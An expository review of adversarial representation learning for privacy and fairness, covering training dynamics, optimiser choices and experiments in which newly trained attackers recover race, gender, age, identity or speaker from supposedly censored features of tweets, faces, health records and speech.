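Without the adversarial loss, a classifier could identify the person in 75.1% of CelebA photographs from the half of the features meant for the task. A newly trained classifier still identified 6.1% after adversarial training with plain entropy and 0.7% after training with focal entropy. Accuracy on facial attributes such as smiling was 90% with both kinds of entropy. Klein and Nabi put chance below 0.1%, so even 0.7% is at least seven times chance.

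Another of their tests, devised by Roy and Boddeti, uses pictures from 100 classes in 20 groups of five. The features should reveal the group, such as "fish", but not the class, such as "trout". Focal entropy raised accuracy on the group from 70% to 82%, while the attacker's accuracy on the class stayed at 16%. That is about as low as the attacker's accuracy can go when the features reveal the group 82% of the time, because anyone who can name the right group that often can pick one of its five classes at random and be right 16.4% of the time. No encoder could reach the 1% that both papers give as the ideal for the attacker and still produce useful features.

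Klein and Nabi's comparisons with other methods need some caution. They list the lighting leakage of Roy and Boddeti's method on Yale B as 57%, but Roy and Boddeti reported 40.2%. Klein and Nabi's comparison of plain and focal entropy is more reliable because they ran both versions themselves.

### Replacing the smile

Another remedy is to replace the true value with a false one. Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes*, do this with photographs. A first network, the filter, tries to remove the sensitive attribute, such as whether the person is smiling. A coin toss then selects a new value, and a second network, the generator, draws it into the picture. A limit on distortion keeps the result close to the original. Because the output is still a photograph, existing software needs no modification to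 use it.

They first compared the possible objectives on points in a plane. The points came from two clusters, and each point's cluster was its sensitive attribute. The older objective moved each cluster to the opposite side of the adversary's boundary, much as in the example with reversed signs. The entropy objective gathered both clusters near the boundary. With the generator added, each point landed on a random side of the boundary.

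On CelebA, they trained a new attacker to detect the original smile in the altered photographs. Its accuracy depended heavily on how much distortion they allowed, and 50% would mean no leak:

| Method | Attacker's accuracy, distortion limit 0.001 | Attacker's accuracy, distortion limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 89.3% | 69.2% |
| Generator only | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| Filter and generator | 88.7% | 54.1% |

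At the lower distortion limit, the predictions of a classifier trained on ordinary photographs matched the randomly chosen expression 82.4% of the time. On unaltered photographs, the match rate would be about 50%, because the coin toss agrees with the real expression half the time. So the old classifier usually detected the false expression, while the new attacker could still detect the true one. A smile also tightens the eyelids and wrinkles the skin, and some of these traces may have survived.

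The filter matters because without it the generator can leave a photo untouched whenever the coin toss matches the real expression. An attacker who can tell altered photos from untouched ones can then work out the real expression. Martinsson and colleagues found a similar weakness in StarGAN, an existing tool for editing faces. Its edited photos looked convincing to people, but newly trained attackers recovered the sensitive attribute with roughly 90% accuracy.

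Random replacement also changes related attributes. When Martinsson and colleagues replaced the lipstick attribute, a classifier's gender predictions changed with it (correlation −0.44). This would make the gender information less reliable for an analyst who needs it.

### Circling the solution

Reversed cues would do little harm if training eventually settled at features that reveal nothing. A very small game illustrates why it may not:

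min over x, max over y: x · y

Let x be how strongly the features encode the attribute, with a sign for the direction of the cue, and let y be the adversary's weight. The product is the adversary's payoff. The solution is x = 0 and y = 0. If both players move at the same time with a step size of 0.1, the updates are:

x ← x − 0.1y

y ← y + 0.1x

Both updates use the old values. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the game develops as follows:

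| Step | Encoding x | Adversary's weight y | Adversary's payoff xy | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | −0.03 | 1.08 |
| 24 | −0.82 | 0.77 | −0.63 | 1.13 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 1.17 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.20 | 1.64 |

At step 16 the encoding has nearly vanished, but the adversary's weight is large and pushes x past zero. At step 24 the adversary does worse than if it had ignored the features, and a developer who watched only its payoff might stop there. But the attribute is still clearly encoded, with its sign reversed, and an attacker can recover it by choosing a y with the same sign as x. x comes within 0.1 of zero in only 5 of the 100 steps, and it never stays there.

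Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that each simultaneous step of size η multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + η². A smaller step slows the outward drift but cannot stop it. If the players take turns, so that y responds to the new value of x, the distance stays bounded but does not shrink to zero. With steps of 0.1, it stays between 0.97 and 1.03, and x keeps swinging between about 1 and about −1. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends both results to games in which each player has many weights, provided the alternating steps are not too large. Alternating updates, which Feutry and colleagues found more dependable than simultaneous ones, can therefore prevent the outward drift but do not bring the players to the solution.

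Gidel and colleagues recommend extrapolation. Both players take a trial step, compute the gradients there, and then return to where they started and update using those gradients. This lets each player account for the other's move. In the xy game, extrapolation multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴ at each step, so after 100 steps of size 0.1 the distance would be 0.61 instead of 1.64.

The game leaves out the task and all randomness in the data, and real networks may converge when the game does not. Convergence also depends on the encoder's loss. Roy and Boddeti studied a slightly larger game, with one weight each for the encoder, the adversary and the task classifier. When the task classifier's weight was zero, the other two weights circled the solution under the older objective but converged to it under the entropy objective. Every training example in this game had the same input,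 so the game illustrates how training behaves but cannot be used to measure leakage.

### Steadier steps for gradient reversal

Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed gradient reversal as a game among the encoder, the task classifier and the adversary. Near a solution, the networks' weights can move in two ways at once: towards the solution and around it. The xy game has only the second kind of motion. If there is also some pull towards the solution, infinitely small steps would eventually reach it. But gradient descent takes straight steps of finite length along a curved path, and each one ends slightly outside the curve. If the pull has strength p and the rotation a greater speed r, the learning rate η must satisfy:

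η < 2p / (r² − p²)

In one of the paper's examples, p is 3 and r is about 99, which limits the learning rate to about 0.0006. The paper prints 0.0062, but its formula gives a tenth of that. Ordinary training of a single network doesn't have this problem, because the weights follow the slope of one loss and do not rotate.

Acuna and colleagues replace gradient descent with Runge–Kutta methods, a standard numerical way of following curved paths. The simplest version computes the gradient at the current weights, takes a trial step, computes the gradient again and moves along the average of the two gradients. It adds no settings to tune. Each step requires more computation, but took less than twice as long in their implementation.

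They tested it on VisDA-2017, where a network learns from computer-generated images of objects and must recognise the same kinds of objects in real photographs. It raised accuracy on the photographs to 73.8%, from 71.7% with gradient descent with momentum. When combined with a stronger adaptation method, it raised accuracy from 72.9% to 76.4% and cut the number of training steps from 29,500 to 10,500. In a test on handwritten digits, extrapolation performed worse than plain gradient descent because it could not train at learning rates above 0.006. The method that works best in the xy game is therefore not necessarily the best for a real network.

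Like Ganin and Lempitsky's experiments, these measured only accuracy on new images, so the benefit for privacy is unproven. The new optimiser follows the true path more accurately, but it does not create a pull towards the solution where none exists. In the xy game the true path is a circle, so after 100 steps of 0.1 the optimiser would still be circling, at a distance of 1.001 from the solution.

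### Who moves first

Acuna and colleagues define a solution as a local Nash equilibrium, a point where no network can reduce its own loss by a small change while the others stay as they are. They chose it because gradient reversal usually updates all the networks at once. This definition suits games in which the players choose without knowing each other's choices. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, contend that most adversarial problems in machine learning are instead leader-follower games, in which the leader commits to a choice and the follower responds after seeing it. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) takes the same view.

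Privacy attacks clearly have this order, since the developers release a fixed encoder and the attacker trains against it. The encoder should therefore minimise the payoff of the best response:

φ(x) = max over y: f(x, y)

Here x stands for all the encoder's weights, y for the attacker's, and f for the attacker's payoff. Jin and colleagues give an example in which the order changes the answer:

f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y²

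Let x again be the strength of the encoding. If the adversary's weight y stays at 0, the payoff is −x², and the encoder can reduce it by encoding the attribute more strongly in either direction. The point x = 0, y = 0 is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. But an attacker who sees x will choose y = 2.5x, which makes the payoff 5.25x². Against this attacker, the encoder does best at x = 0, where it hides the attribute completely, whereas an evaluation against the unchanged adversary would wrongly favour encoding it more strongly.

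Another advantage of the leader-follower definition is that the leader always has a best choice if the payoff is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded ranges, whereas some games have no Nash equilibrium. However, finding that choice is computationally intractable in general.

Training can come closer to the leader-follower game if the adversary learns much faster than the encoder. Jin and colleagues show that as the ratio of the adversary's learning rate to the encoder's grows without limit, the stable points of training become local solutions of the game, apart from some borderline cases. They also analyse a procedure that finds a nearly optimal adversary before every encoder step. This procedure converges, whereas plain gradient training can cycle forever. However, if the adversary is not fully optimal, this adds an error that further encoder steps cannot remove. The encoder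 may also stop at a point where no small change helps, even though a better encoder exists.

In the xy game, suppose y can range only from −1 to 1. The best response to any positive x is y = 1, so each encoder step of 0.1 lowers x by 0.1, and x reaches zero after ten steps.

### Solving for the adversary exactly

Training a neural network to its optimum before every encoder step takes a lot of computation. Sadeghi and colleagues avoid this by replacing the adversary and the task classifier with kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved relationships but has an exact solution. For each batch of examples, their method finds the best weights by solving a set of linear equations, and backpropagation carries the gradient through that solution to the encoder. Only the encoder still learns by gradient steps, which avoids the cycling that can occur when the adversary does too. The computation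 grows with the cube of the batch size but remains practical for batches of tens or hundreds of examples.

They tested the method on credit records of 1,000 people, with creditworthiness as the task and age group as the sensitive attribute. After freezing the encoder, they trained new classifiers for both:

| Features | Accuracy on credit | Attacker's accuracy on age group |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 80.0% | 87.0% |
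| Ordinary adversarial training | 76.5% | 87.1% |
| Adversarial training with extrapolation | 75.6% | 86.8% |
| Exact adversary | 76.7% | 80.1% |

An attacker that always guessed the larger age group would be right about 81% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training therefore lowered accuracy on the task without hiding age, while the exact adversary reduced the attacker's accuracy to chance. The dataset is small, and the attacker's accuracy after ordinary training varied by 5.7 points (one standard deviation) across five runs, but that instability is also a problem for a developer who has to release one encoder.

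On CelebA, the exact adversary helped when the task and sensitive attributes overlapped. With high cheekbones as the task and smiling as the sensitive attribute, it gave a better and more stable compromise than either form of gradient training. It had no such advantage when the task was smiling and the sensitive attribute was gender, because the two are almost unrelated and every method hid gender without reducing accuracy on smiling.

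The same principle applies to certifying a fixed encoder. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) defines the optimal adversary as the model that, using the fixed features, produces the largest gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. When the decision and attribute are both binary, this gap equals the absolute covariance between them divided by the attribute's variance. If the groups are equally large and a model's decision matches the attribute 90% of the time, the covariance is 0.2 and the variance is 0.25, so the gap is 0.8. The method trains an adversary to maximise this covariance before testing whether the features are fair.

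These adversaries are still optimal only within a chosen family of models and for a particular set of examples. An attacker may use a different model and more data.

### What the adversary cannot detect

Suppose again that the representation is one number, z, which is 0 for every woman, +1 for half the men and −1 for the other half. A logistic regression's estimate of the probability that someone is a man can only rise or only fall as z increases. Since the men are spread equally on both sides of the women, it does best by ignoring z and giving everyone a probability of 0.5. Its loss is then 0.69, the same as for features that reveal nothing. An attacker who squares z gets 0 for every woman and 1 for every man.

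Neither of the earlier remedies helps here. The adversary is already at its best response, so faster or steadier training cannot improve it. Its predictions have the maximum possible entropy, so Roy and Boddeti's objective does not penalize the features. The encoder receives information about the attribute only through the adversary's gradient, which is zero when the adversary gives z a weight of zero.

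A larger representation has more features that can retain traces of the sensitive attribute. If two features both reveal gender and the adversary uses only the first, the encoder receives no signal to change the second. A capable adversary would learn to use the second once the first stopped revealing gender, but training may end before it does.

Proofs that an adversarial method removes information usually exclude these cases by assumption. *TEA* (2026), which erases concepts from text-to-image systems, is a recent example. Its encoder is trained to make prompts that contain the concept indistinguishable from neutral "anchor" prompts. Assuming that the encoder and the adversary both have enough capacity, the paper proves that the game has an equilibrium where the two sets of features have the same distribution and the best adversary outputs one half for every prompt. An adversary without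 enough capacity could also output one half for every prompt when the distributions differ, as the logistic regression does with the squared cue.

Training the adversary on too few examples can have the same effect as making its network too small. Suppose a representation has 1,000 features. Each averages 0.05 for women and −0.05 for men, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. One feature alone identifies gender correctly 52% of the time, but the best weighted combination of all 1,000 does so 94% of the time.

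An adversary that estimates these averages from 100 labelled people will be right only about 76% of the time on new people. About 80% of the squared size of its weights comes from random error in the sample. If the encoder deletes the one combination of features that this adversary uses, the adversary does no better than chance. But that combination was mostly noise, so an attacker with plenty of labelled examples can still identify gender 92% of the time.

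A developer may have sensitive labels for only a few users when training the adversary, while an attacker can use a large public collection of labelled faces and may detect traces of the attribute that the adversary missed. Some developers use several adversaries or restart them during training, which makes it less likely that all of them miss the same trace.

Few experiments vary only the size of the attacker. Klein and Nabi compared a classifier similar to their training adversary with one of about twice its capacity. On CelebA, the larger one identified 0.9% of people and the smaller one 0.7%, and the difference stayed roughly constant however long the two trained. Capacity seems to have mattered little here. But the larger classifier was the same kind of network with an extra block of layers, and both learned from the same photographs, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker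 who uses a different kind of model or has many more labelled faces.

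## What retrained attackers recover from text, face and health features

Elazar and Goldberg tested adversarial training with an attacker that had the same architecture as the training adversary and learned from the same labelled tweets, but started training only after the encoder was finished. The adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, about chance, while the attacker reached 56.0%.

### The same network, trained again

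The encoder was an LSTM, a network that updates a list of 300 numbers after reading each word of a tweet. The final list is the representation. The task classifier, the adversary and the attacker were small networks with one hidden layer each.

One task was to predict sentiment, defined as whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis before the researchers deleted them. The other was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, with the names also deleted. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that each racial group wrote half the tweets with each task label. A tweet's sentiment therefore doesn't help predict the writer's race, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

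The race labels come from a corpus whose compilers inferred race from the author's location and the words of the tweet. African-American English and Standard American English served as proxies for Black and white authors. The attacker is therefore predicting something closer to dialect than to self-reported race, and the researchers describe the data as an extreme case in which language strongly predicts the label. The gender and age labels are more reliable because annotators took them from the online profiles of 436 Twitter users.

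| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no defence | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the race leakage from the sentiment features, but only about a sixth of the gender leakage. The adversary's accuracy was around 50% in all four settings, so it did not reveal this difference. The adversary had the same capacity as the attacker, but it had to adapt to an encoder that kept changing.

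Overfitting was another possible explanation, since adversarial training might have removed the attributes from the encoder's features for the training tweets but not for new ones. To check, Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% for gender to 64.3% for race, so the encoder had not fully removed the attributes even for the tweets it was trained on. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker predicted race from the sentiment features with 59.7% accuracy. The 56.0% in the table therefore understates the risk to people who use the encoder later.

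Balanced data also make the defender's job easier. In a skewed version of the experiment, race and sentiment were correlated in the encoder's training data. The attacker still trained and was tested on balanced tweets, so it could not succeed by inferring race from sentiment alone. Its accuracy on undefended features rose from 64.5% in the balanced version to 73.5% in the skewed one, where adversarial training lowered it to 60.6%. Accuracy was higher still, at 84.7%, on features from DeepMoji, a ready-made encoder that other researchers had trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. A network trained directly to predict race from the experiment's tweets reached 83.9%.

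### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

An obvious response is to make the adversary stronger. Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, raised its weight λ from 1 to as much as 5, and trained the encoder against several adversaries at once, each starting from different random weights. The table gives the new attacker's accuracy for some of these settings, with race hidden during the sentiment task and gender and age during the mention task:

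| Training adversary | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| One, 8,000 units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| One, λ = 1.5 | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Two | 57.4% | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Five | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Five adversaries was the only setting that lowered all three figures, but it nearly prevented the encoder from learning. Sentiment accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data and began to rise only in the sixth. With ten adversaries, the encoder could not learn the task. Raising the weight to λ = 3 increased the attacker's accuracy on race to 60.2%, and at λ = 5 the encoder again failed to learn, with sentiment accuracy staying at 50% throughout.

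Smaller differences in the table may be noise, because Elazar and Goldberg report one figure per setting and no spread between runs. The differences were larger on the skewed data, where two adversaries raised the attacker's accuracy on race from 60.6% to 70.8%, while five lowered it to 58.6% and reduced sentiment accuracy from 76.8% to 71.5%. A developer could not have predicted these results without training a new attacker for each setting. Restarting the adversary at intervals, starting its training early, adding hidden layers and adding dropout (randomly switching off units during training) did not improve the results further.

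*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* describes a network that predicts a mouse's age from the activity of its genes. Its features were trained to hide the animal's sex, the tissue, the measuring platform and the dataset of origin. A logistic regression trained on the finished features still recovered a considerable part of this information, even though the adversary had made five updates in each training step and the encoder only two against it. The regression's balanced accuracy mostly fell as the adversary's weight increased, but the attributes remained detectable.

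The paper suggests two explanations: the adversary may have had too little capacity, or the attributes may be correlated with age. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the result, because the adversary had several layers and the attacker was only a linear classifier. Correlation could explain why some information has to remain in the features, but not why the adversary failed to detect it.

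Even perfect removal would guarantee less for fairness than Elazar and Goldberg conclude. In an appendix, they prove that features that leak nothing about the protected attribute give demographic parity on balanced data. They then derive equality of odds, or equal error rates, which doesn't follow. Suppose a model labels every tweet by a white author correctly and tosses a coin for every tweet by a Black author, and its features encode only its answer. Both groups get a positive answer half the time, so the features reveal nothing about race. Yet the error rate is 0% for white authors and 50% for Black authors.

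### Rare words and unevenly exposed authors

To locate the leak, Elazar and Goldberg took apart two encoders trained on the sentiment task, one undefended and one trained against five adversaries. Each has a table of word embeddings, which assigns every word a list of numbers, and a recurrent network that combines these lists. They swapped the parts and trained new attackers to predict race:

| | Undefended embeddings | Defended embeddings |
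|---|---|---|
| Undefended recurrent network | 64.5% | 67.8% |
| Defended recurrent network | 59.3% | 54.8% |

The recurrent network matters more, since replacing it changes the attacker's accuracy by 5 to 13 points. One hybrid leaks more than the fully undefended encoder, possibly because the parts of each hybrid were never trained together. Both hybrids still supported sentiment prediction, at 65.4% and 60.9% accuracy, so the swap did not simply break them.

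The researchers also repeated the standard experiment ten times from different random starts and trained an attacker on each encoder. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on 946 tweets from a test set of about 10,000, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82%. Some tweets can therefore leave their authors much more exposed than an average accuracy near 56% suggests. A real attacker would have only one encoder and could not compare ten attackers' predictions, but could look for a similar minority of tweets among its most confident predictions.

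Many of the correctly identified tweets contained distinctive spellings or grammar, such as "Bestfrand" or "Going over Bae house". Words that appeared only in the consistently classified tweets were also rarer in the training data than words that appeared only in tweets on which the attackers split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words receive too few updates for adversarial training to remove the sensitive attribute from their embeddings. This is plausible because a word's embedding changes only when the word occurs in a training example. But rare spellings may instead be more characteristic of a dialect, and comparing word frequencies cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

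### Whether the cues hold for other people

An attacker that succeeds on one collection of tweets may have learned patterns peculiar to that collection. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues investigated this possibility in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They distinguish cues that hold in most contexts, such as the phrase "as a mother", from cues that hold in one kind of text and from coincidences in a finite sample. The word "bling", for example, might point to one age group in reviews of accessories and another in reviews of films.

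They reran the original code for gender and age with mention detection as the task, but did not repeat the race experiments. They set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data, then applied the attackers to these tweets and to other collections:

| Test data | Age, no defence | Age, adversarial training | Gender, no defence | Gender, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
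| Same collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets labelled by crowdworkers | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on correlations specific to the original sample. Most of the results, including those for other Twitter data, support this conclusion. The exception is age prediction on blogs, where the attacker reached 55.1% accuracy from the defended features, higher than on new authors from the collection it was trained on. If the 8,000 test sentences were independent, guessing would rarely score more than about one percentage point from 50%, but sentences by the same author are not independent, so the real margin is wider.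 The paper does not explain the blog result.

The cues were also hard for people to see. Barrett and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to guess the author's gender for tweets that the attackers had classified correctly and most confidently. The average ratings for tweets by men and by women did not differ significantly.

Elazar and Goldberg show that an adversary's chance-level accuracy does not prove the features are free of the sensitive attribute, because a second network of the same design can recover information the first one missed. This holds even if the cues are specific to one dataset. Barrett and colleagues, who describe their findings as "orthogonal" to the earlier paper's main contribution, show that a successful attack on one sample is weak evidence of a general bias towards gender or age. This matters for fairness because an accidental correlation will not affect decisions about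 new people.

Their results also do not show that features of blogs or reviews are safe, because they applied old attackers to these new collections without training new ones there. Someone with labelled blog posts could train a new attacker and might find cues that the Twitter attacker never encountered. Attackers trained on undefended features transferred just as badly, so poor transfer is not evidence that adversarial training worked.

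The right test for a privacy claim depends on where the attacker gets labelled examples. A hospital that contributes its patients' records to a shared dataset has examples from close to the population it wants to attack, so results within one collection are informative. An outsider with unrelated data is in a situation more like the transfer test. The 59.7% result for race falls between these cases because the tweets were new to the encoder but came from the same corpus. Neither paper tested race on a different corpus.

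### Seven datasets and two kinds of censoring

Song and Shmatikov extended the test from tweets to faces, scenes, reviews and medical records. They call attribute removal "censoring". Their training adversary and attacker again had the same architecture, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. The attacker had half as many labelled examples as there were in the encoder's training set.

Besides adversarial training, they tested a method based on one information-theoretic objective:

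maximise I(Z;Y) − β · I(Z;X) − λ · I(Z;S)

The first term rewards information about the task label Y, the second penalises information about the input X, and the third penalises information about the attribute S. These quantities are hard to compute for a neural network, so training approximates them using a decoder trained to reconstruct the input from the features and the attribute.

The table gives the attacker's accuracy:

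| Dataset | Task | Sensitive attribute | Chance | No censoring | Adversarial | Information-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Mortality index | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| UTKFace | Gender | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| FaceScrub | Gender | Identity | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 10.6% |
| Places365 | Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
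| Twitter | Author's age | Author | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | – |
| Yelp reviews | Review score | Author | 15.9% | 33.1% | 27.3% | – |
| PIPA photo albums | Identity | Two faces from the same photo | 68.5% | 88.0% | 70.0% | 82.0% |

Adversarial censoring did not reduce the attacker's accuracy to chance on any dataset. It came closest on the photo albums, where accuracy at recognising people fell from 77.3% to 52.0%. On Twitter, age-prediction accuracy fell from 76.2% to 58.0%, yet the attacker could still name the author of about a third of the tweets. The trade-off between privacy and accuracy was much better on UTKFace, a collection of over 23,000 face images, where leakage of race fell by almost half while accuracy on gender fell only from 90.4% to 90.2%.

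The information-theoretic method hid more on several datasets, but usually reduced task performance somewhat more. On Places365, it brought the attacker's accuracy within a percentage point of chance while lowering indoor-outdoor accuracy from 91.4% to 89.8%. On the photo albums, however, the attacker still reached 82.0% accuracy, and task accuracy was only 29.6%.

These leaks are much larger than those Xie and colleagues reported for adversarial training. Song and Shmatikov attribute the difference to the use of logistic regression in the earlier tests.

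Increasing the adversary's weight did not stop the leak here either. On FaceScrub and Twitter, it hurt task performance and reduced the leak slightly or not at all. On UTKFace and Yelp, it made the attacker more accurate. Song and Shmatikov suggest that the adversarial term may overpower the rest of the training, making censoring counterproductive.

### Mapping censored features back

A newly trained attacker can still fall short of what the features reveal. Song and Shmatikov developed a stronger attack, which they call de-censoring. The attacker first trains a separate network to recognise the sensitive attribute in ordinary photos. This gives the attacker an uncensored representation of each photo, in addition to the censored one that the released encoder produces. A small network T then learns to turn the second into the first:

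```
train an auxiliary network on the attacker's photos to predict s
E_aux = the part of that network that produces its features

repeat:
    draw a batch of the attacker's labelled photos (x, s)
    z = E(x)              # censored features from the released encoder
    z_aux = E_aux(x)      # uncensored features of the same photos
    change T to lower the squared distance between T(z) and z_aux
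    change the attack classifier to predict s from T(z)

for a victim's features z*:
    apply T, then the attack classifier
```

The attacker needs query access to the encoder, the original photos and their labels, but not the encoder's weights. The attacker in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments used only features and labels.

On UTKFace, the attacker identified race from uncensored features 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% by chance. Adversarial censoring reduced this to 53.28%, and the mapping raised it to 59.38%, undoing about two thirds of the apparent protection. On Places365, the attacker's accuracy at naming the scene fell from 31.03% to 12.56% with censoring and rose to 19.71% with the mapping. On the health records, the mapping raised accuracy only from 32.00% to 32.55%, because censoring had removed almost nothing.

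The "de-censoring" mapping T can't restore deleted information. It computes its output from the censored features alone, so whatever it reveals about race was already in them. The direct attack scored 53.28% because it failed to extract this information, so that figure doesn't measure how much the encoder removed. T probably improves the attack partly because it learns from many target numbers for each photo, while an ordinary attacker learns from a single label. The extra network also gives the attack more capacity, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

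The mapping helped less against information-theoretic censoring, adding 1.01 points on UTKFace and 0.81 on Places365. Song and Shmatikov attribute the smaller gains to the term that penalises information about the whole photo, which leaves less for a later attack to exploit.

### An attribute missing from the training data

All of these defences require examples with different values of the sensitive attribute. Song and Shmatikov removed that variety by training gender classifiers on UTKFace images of people of a single race. An adversary would have had nothing to learn from these images, because the correct answer never changes. The researchers then passed faces of four races through each finished encoder and trained an attacker on the features:

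| Race in the encoder's training images | Attacker's accuracy on race |
|---|---|
| White | 61.95% |
| Black | 61.99% |
| Asian | 60.85% |
| Indian | 60.81% |
| All four | 62.18% |

Training the encoder on only one race made hardly any difference to how well an attacker could recover race. The features the encoder used to classify gender also distinguished people by race, even though it had not learned race as a category. This is the "overlearning" in the paper's title, and it limits any method that needs a list of attributes to remove, because a developer can't train an adversary for an attribute that nobody thought to label or whose values don't vary in the training data.

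Song and Shmatikov compared networks trained to predict gender with networks trained to predict the sensitive attribute. The lower layers of both learned very similar features early in training. They also trained gender classifiers on equal numbers of photographs of either 50 or 500 people. The network trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point. They conjecture that networks learn more general features from varied data, and that these features are also useful for other tasks.

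They also suggest that it may be impossible to recognise gender from a face without learning features that reveal race. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't prove it, since another censoring method might succeed where the two they tested failed. The Places365 results also show that a network can sometimes lose most of the unwanted information with little damage to the task.

### Clean in one place, exposed in another

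Censoring one layer does not remove sensitive information from the others, so an attacker who has the whole model can build a new classifier on an uncensored layer. Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of a FaceScrub gender classifier and then reused its third layer to identify people. The resulting model was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same small set of photos.

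Censoring the first layer largely prevented this kind of reuse. It reduced accuracy on gender by 1.7 points with an adversary weight of 0.5, and by 45 points with a weight of 1. This attack is possible when a company publishes its whole encoder, but not when an app's server receives only the last layer's features.

Language models pose a similar problem, because they produce many vectors for the same text. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* examines a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, adapted to summarise hospital stays. The researchers applied gradient reversal to the vector at the prompt's last token, or word fragment. They then trained new attackers to predict which of five race categories the hospital had recorded for the patient. The groups were the same size, so chance accuracy was 20%.

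Without gradient reversal, a logistic regression reached 23.0% on this vector. With it, the logistic regression reached 20.3% against the best version of the model, and a small neural network reached 20.6%. Neither result differs detectably from chance. The improvement is modest because the leak was only three points before gradient reversal.

A system might instead store the average of the vectors at all the prompt's tokens, a common way to represent a document for search. A logistic regression could still identify the recorded race from that average about 32% of the time. The researchers then trained against the average directly, with a neural network as the adversary. In the best case, the attacker's accuracy was 30.8%, compared with 31.6% for training without reversed gradients. They suggest that cues scattered over many tokens add up in the average and are harder to suppress.

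The protection of the last-token vector also weakened with further training. The best version came after 1,200 steps, and by 2,000 steps the logistic regression's accuracy was back at 22.7%. Larger weights did not prevent this. After 2,000 steps at a weight of 0.5, the attacker's accuracy was 22.8%, almost the same as with no defence, while the summaries' overlap with those written by doctors had fallen by half. The researchers recommend saving versions throughout training and choosing one by testing each with a new attacker on separate validation data. They did this in their own work and did not use their final test data to choose.

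Removing all information about race from the vector would not hide race from anyone who can read the summaries. A classifier trained on the model's summaries identified the recorded race 29.9% of the time, and one trained on the doctors' own text did so 29.8% of the time. Explicit mentions of race or ethnicity were rare, so the classifiers probably relied on other details of the patients' histories and care.

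## Hiding who is speaking: known and unknown speakers

An adversary that predicts identity learns to recognise the speakers in the training data, but the people who need protection are usually not among them, because no company can collect labelled recordings of all its future customers before it trains an encoder. The encoder therefore has to hide differences between voices in general, although the adversary penalises only differences between the speakers in the training data. This is less of a problem for sex or race, because most people who later use the encoder belong to one of the few groups that the adversary learned to separate.

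An adversary's low accuracy can also be misleading when there are many classes. With 251 speakers, a random guess is right 0.4% of the time, so an adversary that is right 2.5% of the time is six times as accurate as chance.

### Naming a speaker and matching two voices

Researchers can test whether speech features reveal identity in two ways. In identification among known speakers, or closed-set identification, the attacker has labelled recordings of a fixed list of people and must say which of them is speaking in a new recording. The score is the attacker's accuracy.

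In verification, the attacker has recordings of one suspect (enrolment recordings) and a trial recording of an unknown person, and must decide whether the voices match. This test is also called open-set because neither voice needs to appear in the data that trained the attacker's network. It is closer to a real attack, since someone with a few public speeches by a politician could check whether an anonymous voice message came from the same person.

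The attacker's network gives each pair of recordings a similarity score, and the attacker accepts every pair above some threshold. Rejecting a true match is a miss, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. Suppose five same-speaker pairs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five different-speaker pairs score 0.65, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 20% | 40% |
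| 0.55 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.68 | 40% | 0% |

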